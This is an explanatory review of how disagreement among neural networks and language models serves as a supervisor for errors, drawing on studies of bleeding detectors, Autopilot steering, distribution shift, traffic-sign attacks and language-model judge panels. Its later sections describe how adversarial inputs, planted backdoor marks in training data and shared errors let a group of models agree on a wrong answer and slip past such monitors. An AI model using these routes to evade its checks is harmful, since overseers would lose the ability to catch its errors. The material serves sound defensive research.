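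Fridman and colleagues write that disagreement can improve accuracy "arbitrarily" if people supervise the disputed cases. But in their own results, the remaining 10.7% are cases of false agreement, which the person never sees and so cannot correct. These make up 42% of ResNet-50's errors and 14% of the predictions that the system accepts. EMM missed a smaller share of errors, 23%, but it used five networks, and at least one disagreed on 45% of the scans.

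In the driving test, the primary system was the first generation of Tesla's Autopilot, which keeps a car in its lane. The second network estimated the steering angle from changes in the video of the road over the past second. The supervisor worked in three steps:

1. It limited both steering angles to between −10 and 10 degrees and rescaled them to between −1 and 1.
2. It added up the differences over 30 video frames, which is one second.
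3. It raised an alarm if the sum exceeded 10.

An average difference of more than 3.3 degrees over a second triggers an alarm. If Autopilot steers 1 degree to the left and the network 3 degrees to the right for the whole second, they differ by 4 degrees and the sum is 12, which triggers the alarm. If they differ by 2 degrees, the sum is 6 and the car continues without a warning.

The researchers had 420 hours of driving with Autopilot, in which the driver or the system ended automatic steering 6,500 times. They treated each *disengagement* as a situation that a person could handle better. The supervisor distinguished the seconds around a disengagement from ordinary driving with 90.4% accuracy.

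This figure comes from a sample in which half of the seconds were close to a disengagement, meaning within the five seconds before it or the one second after. In real driving, such seconds make up only about 2.6% of the 420 hours. If the supervisor is wrong about 9.6% of each kind of second, four-fifths of its alarms would be false, and the false alarms would take up nearly six minutes of every hour. The same effect occurs with reports of bleeding where bleeding is rare.

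The training data is another weakness. The second network learned to steer from periods when Autopilot was in control, so it learned to imitate the system it was supposed to check. If Autopilot always handled a certain kind of lane marking badly, the network could learn the same mistake and agree with it. Fang and colleagues' networks learned from labelled scans rather than from the cleared model's answers, so they could not copy its mistakes directly.

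Fridman and colleagues also installed the system in a Tesla Model S. A screen displayed both steering angles and warned the driver when they disagreed severely, with a delay of less than 0.2 seconds. They report that the system gave useful warnings several times during an evening rush hour. This shows that a car's computer can run the comparison fast enough, but a single demonstration is not enough to reliably estimate how often the system misses errors or raises false alarms.

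### Checking a purchased model in hospital use

EMM's results also come from a simulation, which assumed that radiologists would correct every error they were warned about. Testing that assumption would require a trial with working radiologists. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used results from a commercial bleeding detector in routine use at 14 hospitals, but checked them only afterwards. The researchers considered it too expensive to run several image models, so they had nine language models read the conclusions of the radiologists' reports on 29,766 scans and decide whether each one described bleeding. They then judged the detector against the language models' consensus.

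This check can reveal that a detector performs badly at a hospital, but it comes too late to stop a wrong answer from reaching the radiologist. It is also not fully independent. The radiologists could see the detector's result when they wrote their reports, so a mistake by the detector could influence the report used to judge it. All nine language models also received the same instructions, which asked about "intracranial" bleeding without defining the term. The models often counted swelling or blood under the scalp as intracranial, although it is outside the skull.

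Flanders and colleagues conclude that an ensemble of language models is more reliable than one model, partly because the detector's results correlated more strongly with the consensus of all nine models (0.57) than with GPT-4o alone (0.52). But the detector is the thing being tested, so closer agreement with it does not show that the consensus is more reliable. Comparison with human judgement is better evidence. Radiologists reviewed 1,490 reports, mostly ones where the detector and the consensus disagreed. On these reports, Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, was the best of the nine models. It recognised 85% of the reports that described bleeding and was right in 78% of the cases where it reported bleeding.

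## Does agreement stay informative when inputs change or are attacked?

A hospital can measure how often unanimous networks are wrong only on scans it already has, and that figure may be misleading later. A new scanner may produce images that look different, but this often makes the networks disagree more, which serves as a warning. Someone who deliberately alters a scan can make the networks agree on a wrong answer, and so can consistent labelling mistakes in the data they all learned from.

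### Estimating the error rate without labels

Distribution shift usually has ordinary causes. Hodge and colleagues mention blurred cameras, vibrating sensor mounts, more fog than the designers planned for, and a program that assumes Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. In each case the system keeps receiving inputs without the correct answers, so its operators can count disagreements but not errors.

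Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that the rate at which two networks disagree can come surprisingly close to their error rate. They repeatedly trained one network design on the same 10,000 photographs of ten kinds of object, each time from a different random start. On average, a network was wrong on 33.7% of the test photographs, and two networks disagreed on 30.7%. Disagreement could have ranged from zero, if the networks made identical errors, to about 67%, if they never erred together. Nakkiran and Bansal had earlier found that the two rates were nearly equal for networks trained on separate data, where this is less surprising.

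The explanation depends on the ensemble being *calibrated*, which means that a label with 80% of the votes, for example, is right 80% of the time. Suppose many training runs read ten signs, each a 20 or a 70, and 80% of the runs vote for 20 on every sign. Two runs picked at random disagree on an average of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the signs. If the ensemble is calibrated, eight of the signs are 20s and two are 70s. A single run is then wrong 20% of the time on the eight and 80% of the time on the two, which also averages 32%. Jiang and colleagues prove that the average disagreement equals the average error for any calibrated ensemble, with any number of labels.

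If five of the ten signs are 70s, the ensemble is no longer calibrated. The votes and the disagreement stay the same, but the average error rises to 50%.

Even in a calibrated ensemble, the disagreement rate matches the error rate only on average across inputs. A disagreement rate of 32% overstates the error rate on a sign that is really a 20, which is 20%, and badly understates the error rate on one that is really a 70, which is 80%. Nakkiran and Bansal found many real images with each kind of mismatch.

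An accurate estimate of average error therefore doesn't show whether any single prediction is correct. In the experiment with object photographs, the error rate of 33.7% and the disagreement rate of 30.7% don't determine how many of the agreed answers are wrong. If the networks always erred on the same photographs but mostly gave different wrong answers, only about 4% of agreed answers would be wrong. If they gave the same wrong answer whenever both erred, about 26% of agreed answers would be wrong.

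Jiang and colleagues also tested the estimate under distribution shift, using photographs, artworks, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of thing. They fine-tuned pre-trained networks on one style and tested them on the others. Disagreement roughly equalled error in all but three of the 12 combinations. The exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

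Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, objected that calibration tends to fail where the estimate matters most. They trained 25 networks on object photographs and tested them on similar photographs and on a second collection that included pictures from another source. Calibration got worse on both as disagreement rose, and was worse overall on the second collection. Operators need labels to check calibration on new inputs, and with labels they can count the errors directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper.

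In Kirsch and Gal's results, the error rate still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so disagreement can remain a useful warning even when it is a poor estimate of the error rate.

### Agreement on the line

A later method corrects for the difference between disagreement and error. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, compared hundreds of networks on familiar and shifted data. For many shifts, networks that were more accurate on familiar data were also more accurate on shifted data, and the results fell close to a straight line. When they did, the agreement rates of pairs of networks also fell on a line, with nearly the same slope and position. Since agreement needs no labels, operators can use its line to estimate accuracy:

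1. They measure each network's accuracy on familiar, labelled data.
2. They measure how often each pair agrees on familiar data and on unlabelled new data.
3. They fit a line to the agreement rates and apply it to the accuracies.

The line has the form

Φ⁻¹(rate on new data) = *a* Φ⁻¹(rate on familiar data) + *b*

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. For object photographs with artificial fog, the agreement rates gave *a* = 0.870 and *b* = −0.239. A network that is right on 95% of clear photographs should then be right on about 88% of foggy ones. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87%.

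The table shows how far three estimates were from the true accuracy on average, in percentage points. The version of Baek and colleagues' method used here also takes each network's own agreement rates into account. The confidence method estimates accuracy from the share of predictions whose confidence exceeds a threshold.

| New data | Agreement on the line | Confidence method | Plain disagreement |
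|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs of the same kinds of object | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| Object photographs with artificial fog | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Satellite images | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Tissue images from other hospitals | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| Pictures from wildlife cameras | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |

The method fails on the tissue images and wildlife pictures, where neither accuracy nor agreement follows a clear line. The tissue images are the closest case to a hospital's new scanner. Networks that were equally accurate on tissue from familiar hospitals differed widely in accuracy on tissue from new ones.

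Operators can at least see the problem without labels, because the agreement rates are scattered too. The other two estimates have no such check. But the estimate can still be inaccurate when the agreement rates fall close to a line. On another set of new object photographs, they followed an almost perfect line, and the estimate was off by 3.9 points.

The method needs at least three networks, but these can be copies saved at different stages of one training run. With such copies, its estimates were off by an average of 2.2 points on one shifted data set and 3.6 on another. The method doesn't work reliably for other kinds of model, such as random forests, whose agreement and accuracy tend to follow different lines.

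### Recent methods and their limits

Operators may only need to know whether a model has got worse. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes D3M, which uses disagreement to detect this. D3M trains one network whose last layer produces a range of plausible outputs. For a batch of inputs, it draws many sets of predictions from this range and records the largest share of predictions in any one set that differ from the network's normal predictions.

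The developers repeat this on many batches of familiar inputs to set a threshold. For example, if the largest disagreement stays below 12% in 95% of those batches, a new batch with 15% raises an alarm. When nothing has changed, about one batch in 20 causes a false alarm. The method is meant to ignore harmless shifts, and Nguyen and colleagues prove that it does so under certain assumptions about the shift. Its main weakness as an ensemble is that the alternatives share everything except the last layer. They would otherwise mostly agree, so the method adds randomness to their predictions.

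An alarm from D3M might lead a hospital to re-examine its model, but it doesn't identify which patients' predictions are wrong, so the hospital still needs a supervisor that checks individual predictions.

Estimates that work on images may also fail on other data. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) studies networks that classify linked items partly by their neighbours, so a shift in one item also affects the others. In a simulated shift, its label-free estimate followed the falling accuracy much better than assuming nothing had changed, but it overshot on two other data sets.

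No label-free method can work for every shift. Suppose a hospital starts counting tiny old bleeds that its doctors used to ignore. The scans look the same and the networks agree as often as before, but more of their answers are now wrong. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) includes an extreme case in which the inputs don't change and the correct labels change at random. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) proves that, for networks that predict a number, any guarantee requires some assumption about the new data.

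If developers can't justify such an assumption, they have to label some of the new inputs. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) calculates how many they need to label when a system outputs a set of possible categories and must be reliable for every category. The number of labeled inputs needed per category grows with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so halving the permitted error requires four times as many.

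### Why an attack can produce agreement

An *adversarial* input is one that somebody has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network misread it. Networks trained on similar images rely on similar patterns, including faint ones that people ignore. Changing these patterns to mislead one network therefore often misleads others too, even those that have a different design and that the attacker has never had access to.

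Co-failure rates from ordinary tests don't predict how often networks will fail together under attack. Eckhardt and Lee's model averages over the inputs that occur in practice, most of which are easy, but an attacker looks for the rare inputs that most networks get wrong. Two networks that fail together on one ordinary image in 10,000 might fail together on every image an attacker has altered. If they also give the same wrong answer, comparing their outputs won't reveal the error.

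Gao and colleagues tested their three traffic-sign networks on images altered by a single-step attack and by a stronger one that refines the alteration over ten steps. The table shows accuracy on 6,315 test images, with the alterations limited to the smaller of two sizes. The last column counts errors that could cause a serious accident, such as reading a speed limit of 30 as 80.

| System | Ordinary images | Single-step attack | Ten-step attack | Dangerous errors, ten-step attack |
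|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.28% | 92.95% | 46.90% | 539 |
| VGG16 | 97.34% | 96.50% | 56.77% | 195 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.16% | 97.32% | 55.47% | 118 |
| Majority vote | 97.89% | 97.66% | 61.74% | 338 |
| Weighted vote | 98.16% | 97.82% | 60.74% | 62 |
| Weighted soft vote | 98.35% | 98.15% | 62.20% | 48 |

The weighted votes give more influence to networks that make fewer dangerous errors, and the soft version adds up the networks' scores instead of counting their top choices. Gao and colleagues conclude that voting makes the system markedly more robust. The clearest benefit is in the last column, where the weighted soft vote made fewer than half as many dangerous errors as any single network. But it still misread 38% of the signs under the ten-step attack.

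The vote is only 5 points more accurate than VGG16, the best member under this attack. The improvement is 15 points in Gao and colleagues' paper because they compare the vote with AlexNet, the weakest member.

Even 5 points may overstate the improvement. In an earlier run, EfficientNetB0 had 57% of the weight, enough to decide every weighted vote. On ordinary images, the weighted vote's accuracy and error counts match that network's exactly, so the vote was probably just repeating EfficientNetB0's answers. Yet under the ten-step attack, the weighted vote scored 60.74% and EfficientNetB0 alone scored 55.47%, probably because the ensemble and the single networks received different altered images. If so, the weighted soft vote improved on EfficientNetB0 by only about 1.5 points on the same images. On a second collection of signs, the weighted soft vote scored 93.07% under the same attack, and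 EfficientNetB0 scored 92.14%.

The experiment also doesn't measure how well disagreement works as an alarm. When all three networks gave different answers, the majority rule used AlexNet's prediction. Some of the 338 dangerous errors may have come from these cases, and a system that slowed the car down instead would have avoided them. The results don't show how often the attacks made all three networks agree on a wrong answer.

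Gao and colleagues do not describe an attack on the vote as a whole. Designers should expect one, because an attacker who knows how the system works can look for a single change to the input that makes all its members predict wrongly. A more demanding test would give the attacker this knowledge and count the wrong predictions that the system still accepts.

An attacker could also take over a member. deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose a defence from distributed computing that keeps a group of computers consistent even if some send false messages. To tolerate *f* faulty members, the system needs 3*f* + 1 members, of which 2*f* + 1 must agree. With one faulty member, three out of four must agree. Any two groups of three share at least two members, and at least one of those isn't faulty, so the groups can't settle on different answers.

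This protects the system from a hijacked member but not from a deceptive input, because all four members may be working as designed and still misread an altered sign. deVadoss and Artzt therefore recommend giving the members different designs, training data and hardware. In one of their examples, four of five modules classify an object on the road as a plastic bag, one classifies it as a person, and the car drives on. If the four are wrong because they share a weakness, they have outvoted the only correct module. I would let a single report of a person slow the car down, even if that caused some false alarms.

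### Faulty training data shared by every member

An ensemble can cope well with wrong training labels if they are random. In *Understanding the Resilience of Neural Network Ensembles against Faulty Training Data*, Chan, Narayanan and colleagues trained seven networks of different designs on images after deliberately mislabelling some, deleting some and duplicating others. The test labels stayed clean. The table compares a majority vote with the most accurate single network.

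| Damage to the training data | Traffic signs: vote | Traffic signs: best network | Object photographs: vote | Object photographs: best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.40% | 94.74% | 90.28% | 92.77% |
| 30% duplicated | 92.02% | 93.21% | 86.93% | 84.57% |
| 30% deleted | 88.26% | 86.43% | 82.02% | 79.35% |
| 30% wrong labels | 91.61% | 89.02% | 79.93% | 72.69% |

The best single network was more accurate than the vote when the training data was clean, but when 30% of the labels were wrong, the vote was ahead by nearly 3 points on traffic signs and 7 on object photographs. Voting also means developers with faulty data don't have to choose a single network, which may be difficult because the networks that were most accurate after clean training were not always the most resistant to faults.

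The random errors did little harm to the vote because they were spread across many wrong labels. When 30% of the labels are wrong, a picture still has a 70% chance of the right label, and each of the 42 wrong labels has a chance of only about 0.7%. No particular mistake is common enough for all the networks to learn it. In one example, four of the seven networks misread a 70 sign after training with 50% wrong labels. The vote failed, but the disagreement was obvious because each of the four gave a different wrong answer.

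Chan and colleagues measured disagreement with a score that, on traffic signs, is 0 for a unanimous vote and about 0.52 for seven different answers. When 30% of the labels were wrong, the score averaged 0.08 if the most common answer was right and 0.34 if it was wrong, so disagreement remained a good sign of error. With 80% wrong labels, however, the ensemble was no better than its members. Going from five networks to seven also brought a smaller improvement than going from three to five.

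Real labelling mistakes are often consistent. If the labellers confuse two similar signs in the same way every time, all seven networks can learn the mistake like any other pattern. An attacker could also plant wrongly labelled images that share a small mark, so that every network learns to connect the mark with the wrong answer. The networks would behave normally until a sign with that mark appeared, and would then agree on the wrong answer. Chan and colleagues tested only random faults, so their results don't apply to either case.

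Tests can also miss consistent mistakes. Developers often split one collection of images into training and test sets, so the same labellers' mistakes appear in both. An answer that repeats such a mistake counts as correct, which makes measured agreement and accuracy look better than they are.

### What a different kind of supervisor adds

A supervisor can often measure the cause of a distribution shift directly. A hospital can record which scanner produced each image and reject scans from any scanner model missing from its tests, however strongly the networks agree. A range check that expects outdoor temperatures in Celsius would reject a Fahrenheit reading of 95, although it might accept one of 40. Supervisors that detect unfamiliar inputs can also catch shifts whose causes nobody listed, but they raise more false alarms. None of these checks helps if the inputs stay the same and the correct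 answers change, as with the tiny old bleeds. The hospital can discover such a change only by having doctors label a sample of recent scans.

How well a supervisor protects against an attack depends mainly on whether it uses the same image as the network it checks. An alteration too faint for a person to see barely changes an image's brightness or number of edges, so a supervisor that checks such properties would probably miss it. If the supervisor is another network that takes the same image as input, the attacker must fool both networks, which is harder but may be possible.

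A digital map is a more independent check, because altering a sign doesn't alter the map. If all the networks read 70 where the map gives 20, the car can keep to 20 until it has better evidence. The map will cause false alarms where roadworks have changed the limit, and an attacker who can falsify the car's position may bypass this check. A second sensor, such as LiDAR, is more useful for obstacles than for signs, because it can confirm that something is standing in the road but can't reliably read a number painted on a flat sign.

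The effect of faulty training data on a supervisor depends on what the supervisor learns from. A supervisor that only looks for unfamiliar images doesn't use labels, so wrong labels don't affect it, but it will accept ordinary-looking signs of a type that was mislabelled in training. If an attacker has planted marked images in the training data, it may treat the mark as familiar too. A supervisor that learns from the network's correct and incorrect predictions is affected by wrong labels, because they determine which predictions count as correct.

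A map or a hand-written rule avoids this problem because it has no training labels. Where no such check exists, as with brain scans, developers can train the checking networks on separate data, but different people must have labelled it. Fang and colleagues trained the open-source bleeding detector and their own networks on different scans from one public collection, so any labelling habits in that collection could still affect both. Labels from a different group of radiologists would make agreement between the detector and the checking networks stronger evidence.

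## Does agreement between language models mean they are right?

Companies train language models on much of the same public text, so it is hard to give two models the separate data and separate labellers that would make their agreement stronger evidence. Many systems still treat agreement as a sign that an answer is right. The agreement can come from three arrangements. In *self-consistency*, the system asks one model the same question many times, with some randomness in how the model picks its words, and takes the most common answer. In a panel, several models answer the question. In the third, one model, the *judge*, assesses another model's answer.

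Comparing repeated answers from one model reveals only mistakes that vary between attempts. A panel can also reveal mistakes that only one of its models makes. A judge may catch either kind, but it will miss any mistake it would have made itself.

### Fifty answers from one model

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people in a graduate computing course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. These models date from 2025 and are no longer current. Each participant put each question to a model 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

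If 45 of the model's 50 answers are B, its self-agreement is 90%. The table shows how often the most common answer to a science question was wrong when self-agreement was at least 80% and when it was lower. The last column is calculated from the others, so it is approximate.

| Model | Wrong overall | Questions with at least 80% self-agreement | Wrong among these | Wrong among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
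| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, same questions | 48% | 62% | 36% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, second group of questions | 48% | 59% | 39% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, second group, reasoning step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% | 70% |

A supervisor that accepted GPT-4.1's answers at 80% self-agreement would have accepted 77% of them with a residual error of 48%, barely better than accepting everything. The same rule worked better for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, especially when it reasoned step by step. GPT-4.1 was no more accurate than mini on these questions but repeated itself more. Ding suggests that the last stages of training may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but did not test this explanation.

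Some of the repeated answers depended on the order of the options more than on the science. Ding shuffled the four options on 48 questions and asked them again. The content of GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same under every ordering for only 56% of the questions, and mini's for 35%. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, although D was the right answer to a quarter of the original questions. A system can detect this false confidence by asking the question again with the options in a different order.

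Other mistakes persisted when people worded the prompt differently. GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of the science questions for every participant who tested them, although only two or three people tested each one on average. A few of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the answer key.

Self-agreement was more informative on the mathematics problems, where a wrong answer can be any of 999 numbers and is less likely to repeat by chance. A system that stopped asking once a consensus had formed also needed only about 20 answers per question instead of 50, without making more errors.

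Ding repeated the science test with three models from Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7), which newer versions have also replaced. The test was small, with 48 questions and ten answers to each. Opus, the largest model, had at least 80% self-agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For Sonnet, 20% of such answers were wrong. Adding a model from another company did not expose all of GPT-4.1's mistakes either. On 14 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Sonnet got wrong, they chose the same wrong option ten times. About five matches would be expected by chance, given how often each model picks each letter.

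### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this on a much larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used published answers from 71 models on Stanford University's Helm leaderboard and 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. The models, which include Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2, are no longer current.

On Helm, where every question has four options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. So if two models on Helm are both wrong on 10% of questions, they give the same wrong answer on about 6% of all questions instead of 3.3%.

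Kim and colleagues found that pairs of more accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when the models came from different companies and had different architectures. This may be because accurate models get most easy questions right, so their remaining errors are on questions with a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key, which other accurate models also get wrong. Some pairs agreed surprisingly often. For example, Google's Text Unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has publicly described a connection.

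Shared mistakes also distort the scores when one model judges others. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for all the others. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions, including all 60 that a weaker model gets right. Both models are then wrong on 20 questions. If they give the same wrong answer on 12 of them, the judge marks those answers correct, and the weaker model scores 72% instead of 60%. A model that is better than the judge is scored too low, because the judge marks it wrong wherever it is right and the judge is not. Their results followed this pattern, and some judges especially inflated the scores of models from their own company.

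Language-model judges do better when they have a reliable answer to compare with. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, on legal questions with reference answers. A language-model judge and human experts who did not know which model had written each answer ranked the models in nearly the same order. But a ranking averages over many answers, so it can be right even if the judge misjudges many of them. In a running system, each answer must be judged individually and without a reference.

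### Nine judges and about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven companies: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. None is among the strongest models today. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. For each pair, Kohli counted the most common answer among 100 people as correct.

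The average error correlation between judges was 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The table compares the panel's majority vote with its best member and with a simulation in which the judges had the same error patterns but erred independently. The first three tasks are about how sentences relate, and in RewardBench the models choose the better of two chatbot answers.

| Task | Effective votes | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Simulated independent judges |
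|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main test) | 2.2 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The best judge matched or beat the whole panel on every task, though designers would need labelled examples to know which judge is best. Methods that give more weight to better judges closed at most 11% of the gap to the simulation, except for one method that did well on one task but worse than a simple majority vote on another. On MNLI, dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points, because its errors were so similar to those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. Asking the judges to reason step by step, which had helped GPT-4.1 mini in Ding's study, raised the correlation between their errors to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

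The judges were still more likely to be right when they all agreed. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs and were wrong on 29 of those (9.1%). When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was wrong 37% of the time. On another 22 pairs, every judge was wrong but their answers differed, so the disagreement gave a warning.

The residual error of 9.1% may not apply elsewhere, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. An "error" on such a pair may be a defensible reading. But ambiguity doesn't explain all the correlation. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes.

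### When 67 models fail together

A larger panel does not solve the problem if there are some questions that every model gets wrong. Chen tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 17 (5.2%). That is about 2.5 times the rate expected from the average correlation between pairs of models, and the gap widened as Chen added models. The models were available in June 2026 and included Kimi K2.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They are much more recent than Kohli's, although companies have since released stronger ones.

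How often every model is wrong depends strongly on how the models have to answer. On 130 science questions from GPQA Diamond with four options each, at least one of 52 models answered each question correctly. Chen removed the options from 79 questions and asked for free-form answers. On ten of them (13%), all the models were wrong. With so few questions, the true rate could be from 6% to 22%.

Co-failure looks rare on multiple-choice questions partly because models can guess correctly. If 52 models each guessed independently among four options, they would all be wrong about once in three million questions. But the system can't distinguish a lucky guess from knowledge, so a vote may not select the right answer even when some model gives it. The free-answer figure could also be wrong, because five language models graded those answers. The graders mostly agreed, but they could share mistakes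 too. The mathematics problems, which a program graded, and a set of programming tasks avoid this weakness. On the programming tasks, 18 models all failed the same five of 63.

Chen also formed every possible trio from 15 of the models. On a hard multiple-choice test, a majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best member of the trio, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. But when the models were about equally good, three different models beat three answers from the best single model by an average of 2.7 points. The error correlation was 0.42 between the different models and 0.80 between repeated answers from the best one. On the mathematics problems, the advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance.

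### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Gorbett and colleagues developed a way to detect some false agreement when the right answers are unknown. They tested it on 15 models with public weights from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J families, ranging in size from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. GPT-J dates from 2021, and none of the five families includes the strongest models of late 2026.

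The method is to ask each model about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. Exactly one of them is true. A model that accepts both has contradicted itself, which can be detected without working out which claim is true. If two models accept both claims, they share an error, because each has accepted the false one. The share of claim pairs on which this happens is the *consistency floor*, the lowest possible rate of false agreement between the two models.

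Gorbett and colleagues give an example with 100 pairs of claims, each containing one true claim and one false one. Both models accept the false claim in ten pairs, so the actual rate of false agreement is 10%. In six of those pairs, both models also accept the true claim. These contradictions can be counted without an answer key, which gives a lower bound of 6% on the rate of false agreement. In the other four pairs, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Those answers are consistent, so they can't be distinguished from agreement on the truth without an answer key.

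No analysis of the same answers can recover those four. If 61 were larger than 72, the same answers would be judged the opposite way, so the answers alone can't show which claim is false. For the same reason, the floor is least informative for models that rarely contradict themselves. Two perfectly consistent models always have a floor of zero, however many mistakes they share. The method also fails if the two claims are not exact opposites. If both are true, accepting both is correct but counts as an error.

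In the experiments, the floor detected a useful share of false agreement. Gorbett and colleagues first corrected for many models' tendency to answer yes to everything, which made contradictions unusually common. On three datasets, covering claims about short texts, yes/no questions and film reviews, between 8% and 37% of what two models both accepted after the correction was false. The floor alone was enough to prove that at least 2% to 11% was false.

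A running system could also use the idea directly by asking about both claims and rejecting any answer where a model accepts both. This would remove the errors counted in the floor but not the consistent errors, and it would require a second question and cause some false alarms.

### Why mixing model families barely helped

Designers often choose models from different families, hoping they will make different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with *probes*, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal values whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but this share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

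This is partly because the mixed pairs included less accurate models. Two of the five families had only one model each, so those two models could appear only in mixed pairs, and they made more errors than average. Gorbett and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the three families that had several models.

| Three families, first type of probe | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
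| Error correlation | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| False agreement expected from independent errors | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| Extra false agreement due to correlation | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Total false agreement | 9.8% | 8.9% |

About half of the false agreement would occur even if the errors were independent, because both models make many errors. Pairing models from different families can only reduce the other half, and it reduced that half by about a fifth. With the second type of probe, total false agreement stayed at 8.4%. These differences are much smaller than those between individual pairs, whose false agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A designer would learn much more by testing particular pairs than by checking which company built the models. In Kohli's panel, the three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies.

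Better accuracy had a larger effect. False agreement fell from 13.3% to 9.1% when Gorbett and colleagues used the first type of probe instead of comparing the models' outputs. The probes made fewer errors, although those errors were at least as correlated as the errors in the outputs.

The system can also look for likely errors among the answers on which two models agree. Gorbett and colleagues ranked these answers by how close the less certain probe was to changing its prediction. This ranking separated shared errors from correct agreement with an AUROC of 0.71 or 0.77, depending on the type of probe. A more accurate probe reached 0.90, which suggests that the best way to find errors shared by two weak models is to check their answers with a stronger model.

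### Disagreement as an error signal

More favourable evidence comes from Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*. In their method, a second model reads the first model's answer but doesn't write one of its own. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or part of a word, so the second model can show how likely it would have been to write the same answer. The signal is the *perplexity* of the answer:

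perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) Σ ln *p*ₜ)

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the answer and *p*ₜ is the probability the second model gives to token *t*. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the perplexity is 10. If both probabilities are 0.9, it is 1.1. In one example, Llama 3 8B gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and Qwen2.5 7B assigns that answer a low probability. The resulting high perplexity flags a confident mistake that Llama's own scores would not reveal.

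The seven models came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 3, Mistral and OLMo 3 families. All have at most 8 billion parameters and are far weaker than current models. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting the first model's errors. *Own uncertainty* is the average entropy of the first model's scores.

| Test | Own uncertainty | Perplexity under a second model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.595 | 0.727 |
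| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.584 | 0.623 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge, no source text) | 0.779 | 0.750 |

On MMLU, the second model's perplexity was the better signal for 12 of 15 pairs, and models of similar size from different families worked especially well. This result and the finding that mixing families barely helps seem to conflict because the studies measured different things. Gorbett and Jana measured how well disagreement exposes errors that the second model does not share, while Gorbett, Shaham and Jana counted the errors that remain when both models agree.

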